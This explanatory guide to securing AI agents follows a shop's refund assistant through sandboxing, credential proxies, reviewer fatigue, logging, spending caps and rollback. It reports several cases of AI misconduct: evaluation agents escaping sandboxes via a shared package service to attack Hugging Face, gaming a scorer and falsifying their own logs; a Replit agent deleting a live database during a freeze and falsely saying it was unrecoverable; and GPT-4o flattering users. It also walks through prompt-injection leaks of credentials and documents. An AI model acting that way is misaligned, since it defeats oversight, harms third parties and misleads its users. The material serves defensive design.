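The shop's payment software can check a refund request because the request has only a few fields, but programs are harder to check. Suppose the shop's developers maintain the refund tool with a coding agent, which writes and runs programs, and the agent asks to run `python3 setup.py`. Approving this routine-looking request authorises whatever code the script contains, as *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out. The developers can limit what the script can reach, or have a person decide whether it runs.

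### What a sandbox stops

A sandbox gives a program access only to chosen files and connections, so nobody has to predict what the program will do. If the sandbox holds only a copy of the refund tool's code, a script that tries to delete the order database will fail, whether an attacker planted the script or the agent wrote it by mistake.

Sandboxes differ mainly in how much they share with the host, the computer they run on. *SideKernel* (2026), which presents a sandbox for coding agents, distinguishes sandboxes that share the host's kernel from those that have their own. The kernel, the core of an operating system, controls files, memory and network connections, so a program that takes over a shared kernel can take over the host.

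| Design | How it works | What it stops | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process limits | The host's operating system restricts one program and everything that program starts | Changes outside chosen folders, connections to unapproved addresses | Flaws in the shared kernel, gaps in the rules, damage inside the chosen folders |
| Container | The program has its own view of files and processes but uses the host's kernel | Ordinary access to the host's other files and programs | Flaws in the shared kernel, settings that expose the host |
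| Virtual machine | Software imitates a whole computer with its own kernel | Most routes to the host, even if the program takes over the imitation computer | Flaws in the imitating software, any folder or service that the team connects |

Some products fall between these designs. gVisor, for example, puts an extra layer between a container and the host's kernel. According to the *Agent Sandbox* documentation from Kubernetes, a project that runs containers across many computers, an attacker who escapes the container reaches only that layer.

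A capable model may be able to escape an ordinary container. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain et al., 2026) found that leading models reliably escaped containers with common configuration mistakes, and a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, later saturated the test. *SideKernel* reports, on anecdotal evidence, that most users of coding agents run no sandbox at all.

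Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a different form of isolation for each of three products. In the chat service, Claude's code runs in a gVisor container that lasts only for the session. Claude Code, the coding agent, runs on developers' own computers under process limits. Claude Cowork, an assistant for office work, runs code in a virtual machine because its users are less likely than developers to understand the commands it would otherwise ask them to approve.

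Stronger isolation has drawbacks. Anthropic first ran all of Cowork inside the virtual machine, so a fault at start-up made the product unusable. It then moved the part that interacts with the user outside and kept only code execution inside. Customers' security teams also complained that their software couldn't monitor activity inside the virtual machine. A virtual machine protects only what is outside it. If an employee connects a folder of supplier contracts, the agent can damage them, so Cowork lets users make a connected folder read-only or forbid deletion.

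### Networks and credentials

A file limit keeps the agent away from most of the shop's data, but the agent has to read some of it to be useful. If it needs 200 real complaints to test a change to the refund tool, it can leak them without touching any forbidden file, as long as it can connect to an outside server. The shop can't take back a leaked customer address the way it can restore a damaged file from a backup.

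Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* treats file and network limits as useless without each other. An agent with open network access can send out any password it can read, and it can gain that access if open file access lets it change the files that enforce the sandbox.

In February 2026 an Anthropic researcher tested what happens when the harmful instruction comes from the user. The researcher emailed a colleague and persuaded them to paste a prompt into Claude Code. The prompt mixed ordinary set-up steps with an instruction to send the colleague's cloud credentials to an outside address, and Claude sent them in 24 of 25 runs. A filter that compares actions with the user's wishes could not catch this, because the user had entered the request. Anthropic concluded that only limits on network and file access would have stopped the attack.

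A list of approved addresses can still let data out, as EchoLeak showed. Cowork had a similar gap. Its network filter allowed connections to Anthropic's servers because Cowork has to contact them. An outside researcher showed that instructions hidden in a file could get Claude to upload a user's documents to an attacker's account on those servers. The filter allowed the upload because it checked only the address. Anthropic now also checks whose account each request uses. Similarly, if the shop approves a courier's website that has a public contact form, the form provides a way to send messages out.

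Keeping credentials outside the sandbox removes the most valuable thing an agent could leak. When Claude Code runs on Anthropic's servers, it never holds the real credential for a developer's code repository. It sends each change to a proxy outside the sandbox, which checks that the change is going to the right place and then adds the credential. The shop's coding agent could work the same way. A misled agent could still submit a bad change through the proxy, but it couldn't leak a credential that would give an attacker lasting access.

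### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI ran ExploitGym, an evaluation that measures whether models can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents using either GPT-5.6 Sol or an unreleased research model trained to be highly persistent. To measure their full ability, it ran them without the safeguards it uses in its products.

The evaluation relied on isolation instead. Each agent worked in its own sandbox, with no direct internet access and no intended way to contact the others. But the agents shared one internal service, which supplied software packages, and they used it to exchange messages and then to reach the internet.

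*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the independent evaluation group METR, found that roughly 1,200 agents sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data.

Impossible tasks seem to have started the attack. No model had solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed. Agents with such tasks looked for a way to fool the automatic scorer and searched Hugging Face for clues about how it worked. OpenAI describes them as looking for solutions online, whereas METR judged that they focused more on understanding the scorer than on stealing answers. They saw a risk that the scorer would check how they had obtained each answer, but OpenAI had never switched on such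 a check. METR also found that agents recognised the attack as outside their task and joined in anyway.

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines, gained administrator access to one group of servers, took credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company replaced the affected credentials, tightened its controls and informed law enforcement. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, six days after the intrusion ended, connected it to Hugging Face the next day, and later shut down the research model. OpenAI staff had investigated an alert on 27 June and found agents exchanging messages through the package service, but the team on call advised that the evaluation could continue.

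METR's figures are estimates. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to read about 1,300 very long transcripts. Some of the agents recorded in those transcripts had found a way to falsify the record of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained small falsifications. OpenAI could also redact the published report, although METR says the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted.

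### Threat models that take isolation for granted

OpenAI's sandboxes blocked direct connections, but the agents could reach a service that had its own connections. A team that draws one boundary around a sandbox and labels it "no internet" would miss this route. The diagram should have arrows from the sandbox to every service it can use, such as the package installer or the log server, and from each service to everything that service can reach. Two sandboxes that share a service may be able to communicate through it.

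A sandbox operator's threat model should describe what an agent could reach after an escape, rather than assume that isolation works. Some analysts still make that assumption. *Who Grades the Agent?* (2026), which studies how agents cheat on coding tests, acknowledges that agents have escaped containers but assumes that others will repair the flaws. That is fair for research on a narrower question, and the paper does consider attacks on the network controls.

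A second barrier helps only if it still works after the first fails. OpenAI now requires virtual machines for high-risk code and limits their connections at two separate layers. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) pairs each agent's virtual machine with another that controls files, network access and credentials. The design is meant to keep those controls working even if the agent takes over its own machine.

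The shop's coding agent is much less likely to attack anything than OpenAI's agents, which were told to find ways into software. In preliminary experiments, using OpenAI's ordinary product instructions and tools made attacks on out-of-scope systems more than a hundred times rarer. But that reduction depends on the model's behaviour, which can change with an update, so the shop shouldn't count it as part of the isolation.

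### Which actions need a person

A sandbox can't contain a refund, because the money has to leave the shop. Software rules can block many bad refunds, and a person can review some of the rest. People miss things, so a threat model should give a reviewer an error rate, as it would a filter:

expected loss = bad requests × share approved × loss from each

If ten bad £50 refunds a day reach reviewers who approve a quarter of them, the shop loses £125 a day instead of £500.

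Review also costs money. A two-minute check by someone paid £15 an hour costs 50p. Suppose one refund in 40 is bad and reviewers catch three quarters of the bad ones. Checking a £50 refund then saves about 94p on average, which is more than the check costs, but checking a £5 refund saves only about 9p. The shop should let software handle small refunds, with a limit on their daily total so that a fraudster can't make thousands of small claims.

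Irreversible actions deserve review even when they cost little, which is consistent with the Five Eyes agencies' preference for reversible actions. A reply that reveals a woman's new address costs the shop nothing to send, but nobody can undo the disclosure. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, suggests that approval requests should show whether an action can be undone, instead of treating all actions of the same type as equally risky.

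### What the reviewer has to see

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a request that looks harmless on its own. A user tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoices into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is ordinary, so a reviewer can see the problem only by knowing what the user asked for and what went into the file.

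The researchers randomly varied nothing about the requests themselves; they compared four ways of showing them. Each of 80 volunteers used one version and decided on 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions:

| What the reviewer saw | Bad requests approved | Good requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
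| The exact action, the user's instructions and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Arranging the facts better may have helped too, but with 20 people in each group the difference between the last two versions could be chance. Even with the best version, people approved almost a quarter of the bad requests. Real reviewers may do worse, because bad requests rarely make up half of what they review.

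If the assistant requests the second £30 refund for the faulty kettle, a reviewer who sees only "Refund £30 on order 4417?" is likely to approve it. The reviewer needs to see the customer's email, the order, the warehouse's record of the return and a line that combines them: "This would bring refunds on this order to £60. The customer paid £30." The shop's software should write that line from its own records, since a misled assistant could describe its request inaccurately.

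*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most approval requests in current products show only one raw command on a single line.

### How approval becomes automatic

Reviewers who see many requests start to accept them without reading them, a problem known as approval fatigue. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission requests. By August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* put the figure at 97%. Most commands are safe, so a high acceptance rate doesn't prove carelessness. The same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude showed them, so they do push back on some requests. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission requests switched off.

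To measure what reviewers miss, Anthropic had a research company pay 1,053 testers to do coding work. Partway through each session, the company replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode, which uses a model to review commands, blocked 89% of the same commands.

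The testers and auto mode also overlapped in what they caught. The testers had refused only six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, or about 5%. Having a tired human review what an automatic filter lets through may therefore add much less protection than the human's own catch rate suggests.

Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers had less to lose than developers working on their own code. Its comparison of real sessions supports the same conclusion but is weaker evidence. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

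People without a software background also approve many actions. In Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 34 people approved or refused every action of a simulated assistant during an imaginary day. They spent about eight seconds on each of 18 decisions and approved 40% of the actions that went beyond what the user had asked for. Some of those approvals were probably sensible, such as letting the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which 30 of the 34 did. Without that item, the rate falls to 32%.

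Fewer requests may not lead to more careful decisions. Another group in Yan's study set rules in advance to allow, forbid or ask about four kinds of action, and mostly chose "ask". They then saw about 11 requests instead of 18, but approved 67% of the out-of-scope actions they were asked about. Setting the rules may have made them feel safer, but Yan assigned some of this group separately, so the groups may have differed from the start.

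*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats reviewers' attention as limited. It argues that a system that sends a reviewer 500 actions a day can be less safe than one that sends five, despite involving more oversight. On this view, the shop should base the number of requests it sends on how well people can judge them.

### Safeguard or scapegoat

Anthropic made automatic review the default but still advises people to manually review high-stakes changes to live systems. One reason is that automatic reviewers also fail. In an earlier test, auto mode missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond its instructions, and Anthropic accepted that this was arguably a step backwards for anyone who checked every action carefully. People may also know things that no record contains, such as that a customer phoned yesterday to say the kettle had started working again.

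The opposing view is that approval mainly gives a company someone to blame. If a developer clicks "yes" 300 times a day and one click deletes a database, the company can blame the developer. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* gives this view some support. User review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports it analysed. In 80 of them, users had set the agent to approve its own actions, and in 31 the request didn't show what the command would do to their files. The paper says users get into the habit of always allowing actions because the requests are excessive and uninformative, which is the designer's responsibility.

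Human approval is a real safeguard if reviewers have enough time and information, and can refuse without falling behind a target. If a shop gives an employee 17 seconds to review each draft and disciplines them for missing an error, it shifts blame to the employee without reducing the risk. The shop can test its review process by adding refunds it knows are bad to the queue, with payment disabled, and counting how many the reviewers catch. It should treat a low catch rate as a fault in the process.

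### How many refunds staff can check

The number of careful checks depends on how long each one takes:

refunds checked a day = reviewers × minutes of review each ÷ minutes per refund

Suppose the shop has three trained reviewers who each spend five hours (300 minutes) a day on refunds, and they take two minutes per refund to read the email, the order and the return record. Together they can check 3 × 300 ÷ 2 = 450 refunds a day. The two minutes is a guess, which the shop should replace by timing its own staff.

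Working faster lets the same people handle more refunds, but they catch a smaller share of the bad ones. They could handle about 1,600 refunds at 33 seconds each, or about 3,300 at 16 seconds. Those are the median times for the best and worst versions in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, where people approved 24% and 55% of the bad requests, respectively.

Careful staff can check 450 refunds a day, which is less than a quarter of the total if the assistant requests 2,000. Software could automatically pay the refunds that pass the shop's checks against its own records. If 1,600 pass, staff would have 400 left to check.

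That still gives each reviewer about 133 decisions a day. Anthropic's testers caught only about one dangerous command in 20 after 50 decisions. Reviewers may stay more attentive to a refund screen that shows the evidence than to a line of code, but the shop would have to measure that with its planted refunds. If reviewers did well for three hours and then began to miss the planted refunds, the team could reliably review only 270 refunds a day. The other 130 customers would have to wait, or the shop would need more reviewers.

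## Detecting, stopping and undoing harm

Some wrong refunds will get past every filter and reviewer, and the shop will pay them. Its loss depends on how soon somebody notices, how quickly it stops the payments and how much money it recovers.

### Tracing an action to its input

When staff find a refund they can't explain, they need to know what led to it. The refund tool could write a record like this for every payment:

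```json
{
  "time": "2026-12-02 14:03:11",
  "action": "refund",
  "order_no": "4417",
  "amount_pence": 3000,
  "email_id": "E88213",
  "memory_notes": ["N0412"],
  "model_version": "M7",
  "prompt_version": "P31",
  "approved_by": "automatic"
}
```

Staff can use the email number to find any white text in the email, and the note number to find a malicious line that the assistant stored months earlier. The version numbers show whether an update came just before the trouble. Microsoft also recommends a signal whenever untrusted data influences an output. The shop could get this signal from the labels that a system like CaMeL attaches to each value.

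Staff should be able to search the log for the records behind an action and for the actions that relied on a record. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory between tasks, recommends linking every outside effect to the records that justified it. If the shop later discovers that note N0412 is false, it can use these links to list the refunds that depended on the note without re-examining the others.

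The payment software should write this log and store it where the assistant cannot access it, because some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face falsified records of their own actions. The shop should keep log entries for at least as long as the assistant keeps its notes, or nobody will be able to trace a refund in June to an email in March. The record above contains only reference numbers, so engineers can investigate many faults without opening customers' emails.

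### What to measure

ETSI requires operators to log system and user actions, and recommends that they analyse the logs for unexpected behaviour and for gradual changes in performance. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US standards agency NIST, sort monitoring into six categories. The shop could choose a measure for each:

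| Category | Question | Measure in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Share of refunds that match a recorded return |
| Operations | Is the service consistent? | Number of emails waiting more than an hour |
| Human factors | Can people understand the system, and is its quality high? | Share of planted bad refunds that reviewers catch |
| Security | Is anyone attacking or misusing it? | Near-identical complaints, and orders looked up per login |
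| Compliance | Does it follow the rules? | Drafts that mention allergens despite the ban |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it benefit people? | Refund rates for complaints in Polish and in English |

Some faults raise no alarm because each refund looks normal. Staff can look for these by checking a random sample of refunds after the shop has paid them. If 1% of refunds are wrong, a sample of 300 will include at least one wrong refund about 95% of the time. Monitoring will still miss some failures, so a day without alarms doesn't show that nothing went wrong.

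### Automatic stops

A simple formula gives the cost of a fault that repeats:

loss = actions per minute × loss per action × minutes until stopped

If the assistant wrongly issues 20 refunds of £50 every minute, the shop loses £1,000 a minute, or £60,000 an hour. If the fault begins at midnight and nobody looks at the account until 9 a.m., the loss is £540,000. A daily cap of £2,000 would stop the payments after two minutes, even if nobody had noticed the fault.

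The existing £50 limit caps the loss per action. A rate limit caps the number of actions in a given time. With a limit of five refunds a minute, the loss could still reach £15,000 in an hour, so a rate limit gives staff more time to react but doesn't end the loss.

The cap would also stop honest refunds. If the software automatically pays 1,600 refunds a day averaging £20, or £32,000 in total, a £2,000 cap on all of them would leave most customers waiting. The shop could apply that cap only to claims that a parcel never arrived, where it has no returned item to check, and set a higher cap for the rest. Once spending reaches either cap, the software should send further requests to staff instead of rejecting them. Otherwise a fraudster could use up the cap each morning and block everyone else's refunds.

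Slow losses can stay under any sensible cap. One wrong £50 refund an hour costs £1,200 a day and £36,000 over 30 days, without reaching the £2,000 cap or the rate limit. The random sample is more likely than either limit to catch these refunds.

Microsoft lists rate limiting, withdrawing access and switching off a feature as responses that software can trigger automatically, but wants people to judge cases that affect users or their safety. The shop should be able to switch off the refund tool while the assistant continues to draft replies. Switching it off must also hold back any draft that promises a refund, or customers will be told that money is on its way when it isn't. ETSI requires organisations to write and test incident and recovery plans. A test at two in the morning would show whether the person on duty can find the switch and has permission to use it.

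### Errors that spread from stage to stage

Suppose the shop divides the work among five models, which read the email, find the order, apply the returns policy, request the refund and write the reply. If each makes a mistake 1% of the time, the share of runs with at least one mistake is:

1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 4.9%

At 50,000 emails a day, that is about 2,450 emails. If a check after each stage catches 80% of the mistakes, only 0.2% get through at each stage:

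1 − 0.998⁵ ≈ 1.0%

This leaves about 500 emails a day. The calculation assumes that mistakes at different stages are independent and that each check catches the same share of them. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) states the same assumptions for a similar calculation. But an email that mentions two orders may cause mistakes at several stages and make the checks miss them. If the checks caught only 20% of mistakes, 3.9% of runs would contain a mistake.

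The calculation also treats every surviving mistake alike, although later stages can correct a mistake or build on it. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) measured this in 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. Compared with a single agent, teams whose members worked separately amplified errors 17.2 times, and teams with a central coordinator that checked the others' work amplified them 4.4 times.

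These figures, which Kim and colleagues estimated from the records of each run, don't mean that tasks failed 17 times as often. Single agents failed on 53.4% of tasks on average and the separate agents on 63.0%, an increase of less than a fifth. Once the researchers accounted for other features of the teams, such as efficiency, error amplification had no statistically significant effect on performance.

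In another experiment, passing an answer along a chain of models reduced unsupported claims. Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Cascade*, ran 500 chains of two or three models, in which each model after the first revised the previous answers to a factual question. In the three-model chains, a score for unsupported claims fell from 0.422 after the first model to 0.272 after the last. Across all the steps, models corrected 35.2% of the faulty claims, left 21.3% unchanged and made 7.3% worse. They also deleted some correct details, and factual accuracy fell from 78.9% to 76.9%.

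Part of the improvement came from which model ran last. In a separate test that varied the order of the models, chains that ended with Llama 3 finished at 0.263 to 0.271, while those that ended with GPT-5.3 finished at 0.326 to 0.338. The shop's five models would also have less chance to correct each other, because each does a different job. For example, checking the order number isn't part of the job of a model that writes replies.

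Planted errors can spread from one agent to another. In *From Spark to Fire* (2026), a single false statement caused widespread failure in tests on six popular frameworks for building teams of agents. Software that tracked the origin of each claim kept the falsehood out of the final result in at least 89% of runs.

The shop could look for its weakest stage by planting a wrong order number at each stage and recording which later models repeat it. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) used individual agents' responses to errors to predict how badly the errors would affect whole systems. The predictions had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the measured results, compared with 0.47 for a method that didn't use the individual responses.

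### Errors in stored memory

Memory can carry a mistake into later conversations. Suppose the assistant wrongly tells a customer that a kettle has a two-year guarantee and saves this in its notes. The note can mislead the assistant next time, and the customer may repeat the mistake in a new email, writing, "Since I still have a year left..."

In *When Errors Become Memories*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) separated these two routes in 144 invented conversations with small models. The errors generally faded as the conversations continued, but those that entered through memory lasted longer. Correcting the user's later questions removed 27.5% of the remaining error, correcting the memory removed 70.2%, and doing both removed 98.3%. The shop should therefore both correct the note and write to the customer.

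Deleting a bad note from an agent's memory may come too late. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) describes how a faulty rule can shape an agent's later work, which the agent then summarises into a new rule with the same fault. Summaries can also introduce new errors. In an example from *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026), a customer has returned defective headphones and wants a refund, but according to the stored summary they want to keep the headphones and receive a replacement, so the agent may open the wrong support ticket. To repair the damage, the shop would have to find every note and action that came from the faulty summary, which it can do only if those links were recorded in the log.

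Correct notes can also go out of date. *Experience Rot* (2026) tested agents on tasks that depended on what they had learned from earlier ones. The agents succeeded 97–100% of the time when that experience was valid, but when it was outdated they succeeded only 46% of the time after one earlier task and 26% after ten. When the shop changes its returns policy, it should delete or recheck the notes that rely on the old one.

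### What the shop can undo

An action is fully reversible only if it meets three conditions (Waghmare and Sufi, *Can You Undo It?*, 2026). Somebody must have a complete record of the earlier state, whoever undoes the action must be able to restore that state without anyone else's help, and nobody outside may have seen, received or acted on the change. A paid refund fails the last two, because the customer has received the money and must cooperate to return it.

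The shop has several partial remedies:

| Method | How it works | Example in the shop | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged changes | Software holds all the changes from a task until it has checked them together | The refund, the new note and the reply wait until they agree | The check can miss a fault |
| Delayed execution | An approved action waits for a fixed time, and staff can cancel it | Each refund waits four hours | Somebody has to notice in time |
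| Snapshot | Software restores a saved copy | The order database returns to last night's state | Today's orders disappear |
| Compensating action | A new action offsets the old one | The shop asks the customer to return the extra £30 | The customer may refuse |

*Cordon* (Chen, 2026) describes a system that stages an agent's changes and holds back their outside effects until the system has examined the whole task. This can catch combinations of steps that look harmless one at a time. A delay is simpler. In the overnight example, a four-hour delay would mean that by nine the shop had paid only the refunds requested before five, reducing the loss from £540,000 to £300,000.

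Restoring a file from a snapshot to undo an agent's change can also erase edits that someone else made after that change, as happened in tests by Waghmare and Sufi. A more careful method merged the two versions when the edits were in different paragraphs and left overlapping edits unresolved.

The order of compensating actions matters. *POLAR* (2026) describes two systems that handle this. SagaLLM plans a compensating action for each step in advance and runs these actions in reverse order if a later step fails. STRATUS keeps a list of what it has done so that a separate agent can reverse it. Some actions can be undone only for a limited time, and *NaSh* (2025) suggests that online services should state the deadline whenever they carry out a request. The shop's software could then alert staff before the deadline for cancelling a payment.

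Restarting a system can also cause harm. If the refund tool crashes after paying but before recording the payment, it may pay again when it restarts. The shop can prevent this by giving each refund a unique number and having the payment company reject any number it has already seen.

Waghmare and Sufi rated 536 tools that agents can call. Of the 203 that could change something, they put 115 (57%) in the least reversible class. The ratings are drafts made with AI help, and the true share may be higher. Sufi reviewed 148 of the tools, also with AI help, and kept the draft rating for 75 but rated 67 less reversible. Few designs include a way to undo changes. *Always-On Agents* found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of the 435 works it examined.

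Nobody can undo a message once someone has read it. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) therefore requires explicit authorisation for actions that no later action can offset. If a shop's AI system sends a reply that tells a woman's former partner where she lives, the shop can at least warn her at once, but only if its log shows whose address was in the reply.

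### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an application with an AI coding agent from Replit. He had declared a freeze, meaning the agent was to change nothing without his approval. The agent deleted the live database anyway (Fortune, 2025). The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

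When Lemkin questioned the agent, it generated an apology that described running unauthorised commands and panicking at empty query results. The apology is poor evidence of why the agent acted, because a model can produce a plausible explanation without any record of the cause. The agent also wrongly told him that he couldn't restore the data. In posts quoted by LatestLY, Lemkin said he was told that every version of the database was gone, but the rollback worked when he tried it. According to Replit's documentation, quoted by The Stack, a rollback included database changes.

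The freeze failed because it was an instruction to the model, and the agent still had permission to delete live data. Rate limits and spending caps wouldn't have helped much, since a single command can empty a database. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced automatic separation of test and live databases, better rollback and a planning-only mode for the agent. According to NDTV, he also promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation.

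Sotiropoulos and colleagues use the case as their example of a rogue agent. Separating the databases would have protected the live data whatever made the agent run the command, though the label draws attention to the model's behaviour. The shop should also write its recovery instructions in advance and practise them, so nobody has to ask the assistant whether the order database can be restored.

### ChatGPT's flattering update

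OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) suggests that the problem came from a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial alone. Developers train a chatbot partly with reward signals, which score its answers and make high-scoring ones more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and newer data. Together, these changes seem to have weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check.

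Before the release, some expert testers told OpenAI that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Staff had discussed the risk of flattery for some time, and the company's published rules for its models discouraged flattery, but no test before the release measured it. The test results mostly looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI gave more weight to those results than to the testers' unease, and later called this the wrong decision.

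The users' approval was especially misleading because people often like flattery, so the fault could raise the score meant to detect it. The shop could make the same mistake by judging its assistant on customer satisfaction, since customers who are refunded £30 twice may be delighted. The shop needs at least one measure that wrong refunds can't improve, such as the share of refunds that match a recorded return.

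By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was behaving badly. Late that night, the company changed the model's standing instructions, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The rollback couldn't undo the effects of advice that people had already followed.

OpenAI then added tests for flattery and said it would treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a release, even when other results looked good. It also planned to let volunteers try some new versions first. It concluded that no release is small, which also applies to a shop whose supplier calls a new model a minor update.

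### Updating the threat model

The shop should revise its list of threats and its estimates after each incident. If staff discover the double refund for the faulty kettle, they should add the missing link between the refund tool and the order database to the map, then check whether other tools have the same gap. They should also add the customer's two emails to the test set, so that they will notice if a later update brings the fault back.

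The logs can improve the estimates too. The developers' original guess counted as one failure already seen in 10,000 emails. If a day's 50,000 emails then produce 12 failures, the new estimate is:

(1 + 12) ÷ (10,000 + 50,000) ≈ 1 in 4,600

The expected number of failures rises from five a day to about 11. If that doubles the yearly loss, a safeguard that seemed too expensive may now be worth buying. Near misses should be treated the same way, because a bad refund that a reviewer happened to stop had already got past every earlier safeguard.

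### Incident databases and reporting duties

A team can also learn from other organisations' failures. The OECD, an association of mostly wealthy countries, runs a public monitor of AI incidents, but its entries need checking. The entry *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), which has an AI-generated summary, refers to permanent data loss, although Lemkin recovered the data. A team that relied on it might miss the case's most useful lesson, that the agent was wrong about the backup.

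Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires serious incidents with high-risk systems to be reported to national authorities. The European Commission published draft guidance on this in September 2025, according to the law firm A&O Shearman. A postponement the Commission proposed later that year is now law, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), so the duties start on 2 December 2027 for most high-risk systems and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

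The amended Act also requires some providers to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. These include companies that build a system on their own general-purpose model, and the largest online platforms and search engines. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also covers systems not designed for this if such images are reasonably foreseeable and the provider lacks effective safeguards. A provider that leaves this misuse out of its threat model may therefore break the law.

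The shop's assistant probably isn't a high-risk system, so the Act wouldn't require the shop to report the double refunds, although data protection law may require it to report a leaked address. Rao and colleagues found that a lack of shared information about incidents makes monitoring harder across the field. If the shop tells nobody about an email that misled its assistant, other shops that rent the same model may have to discover the problem for themselves.
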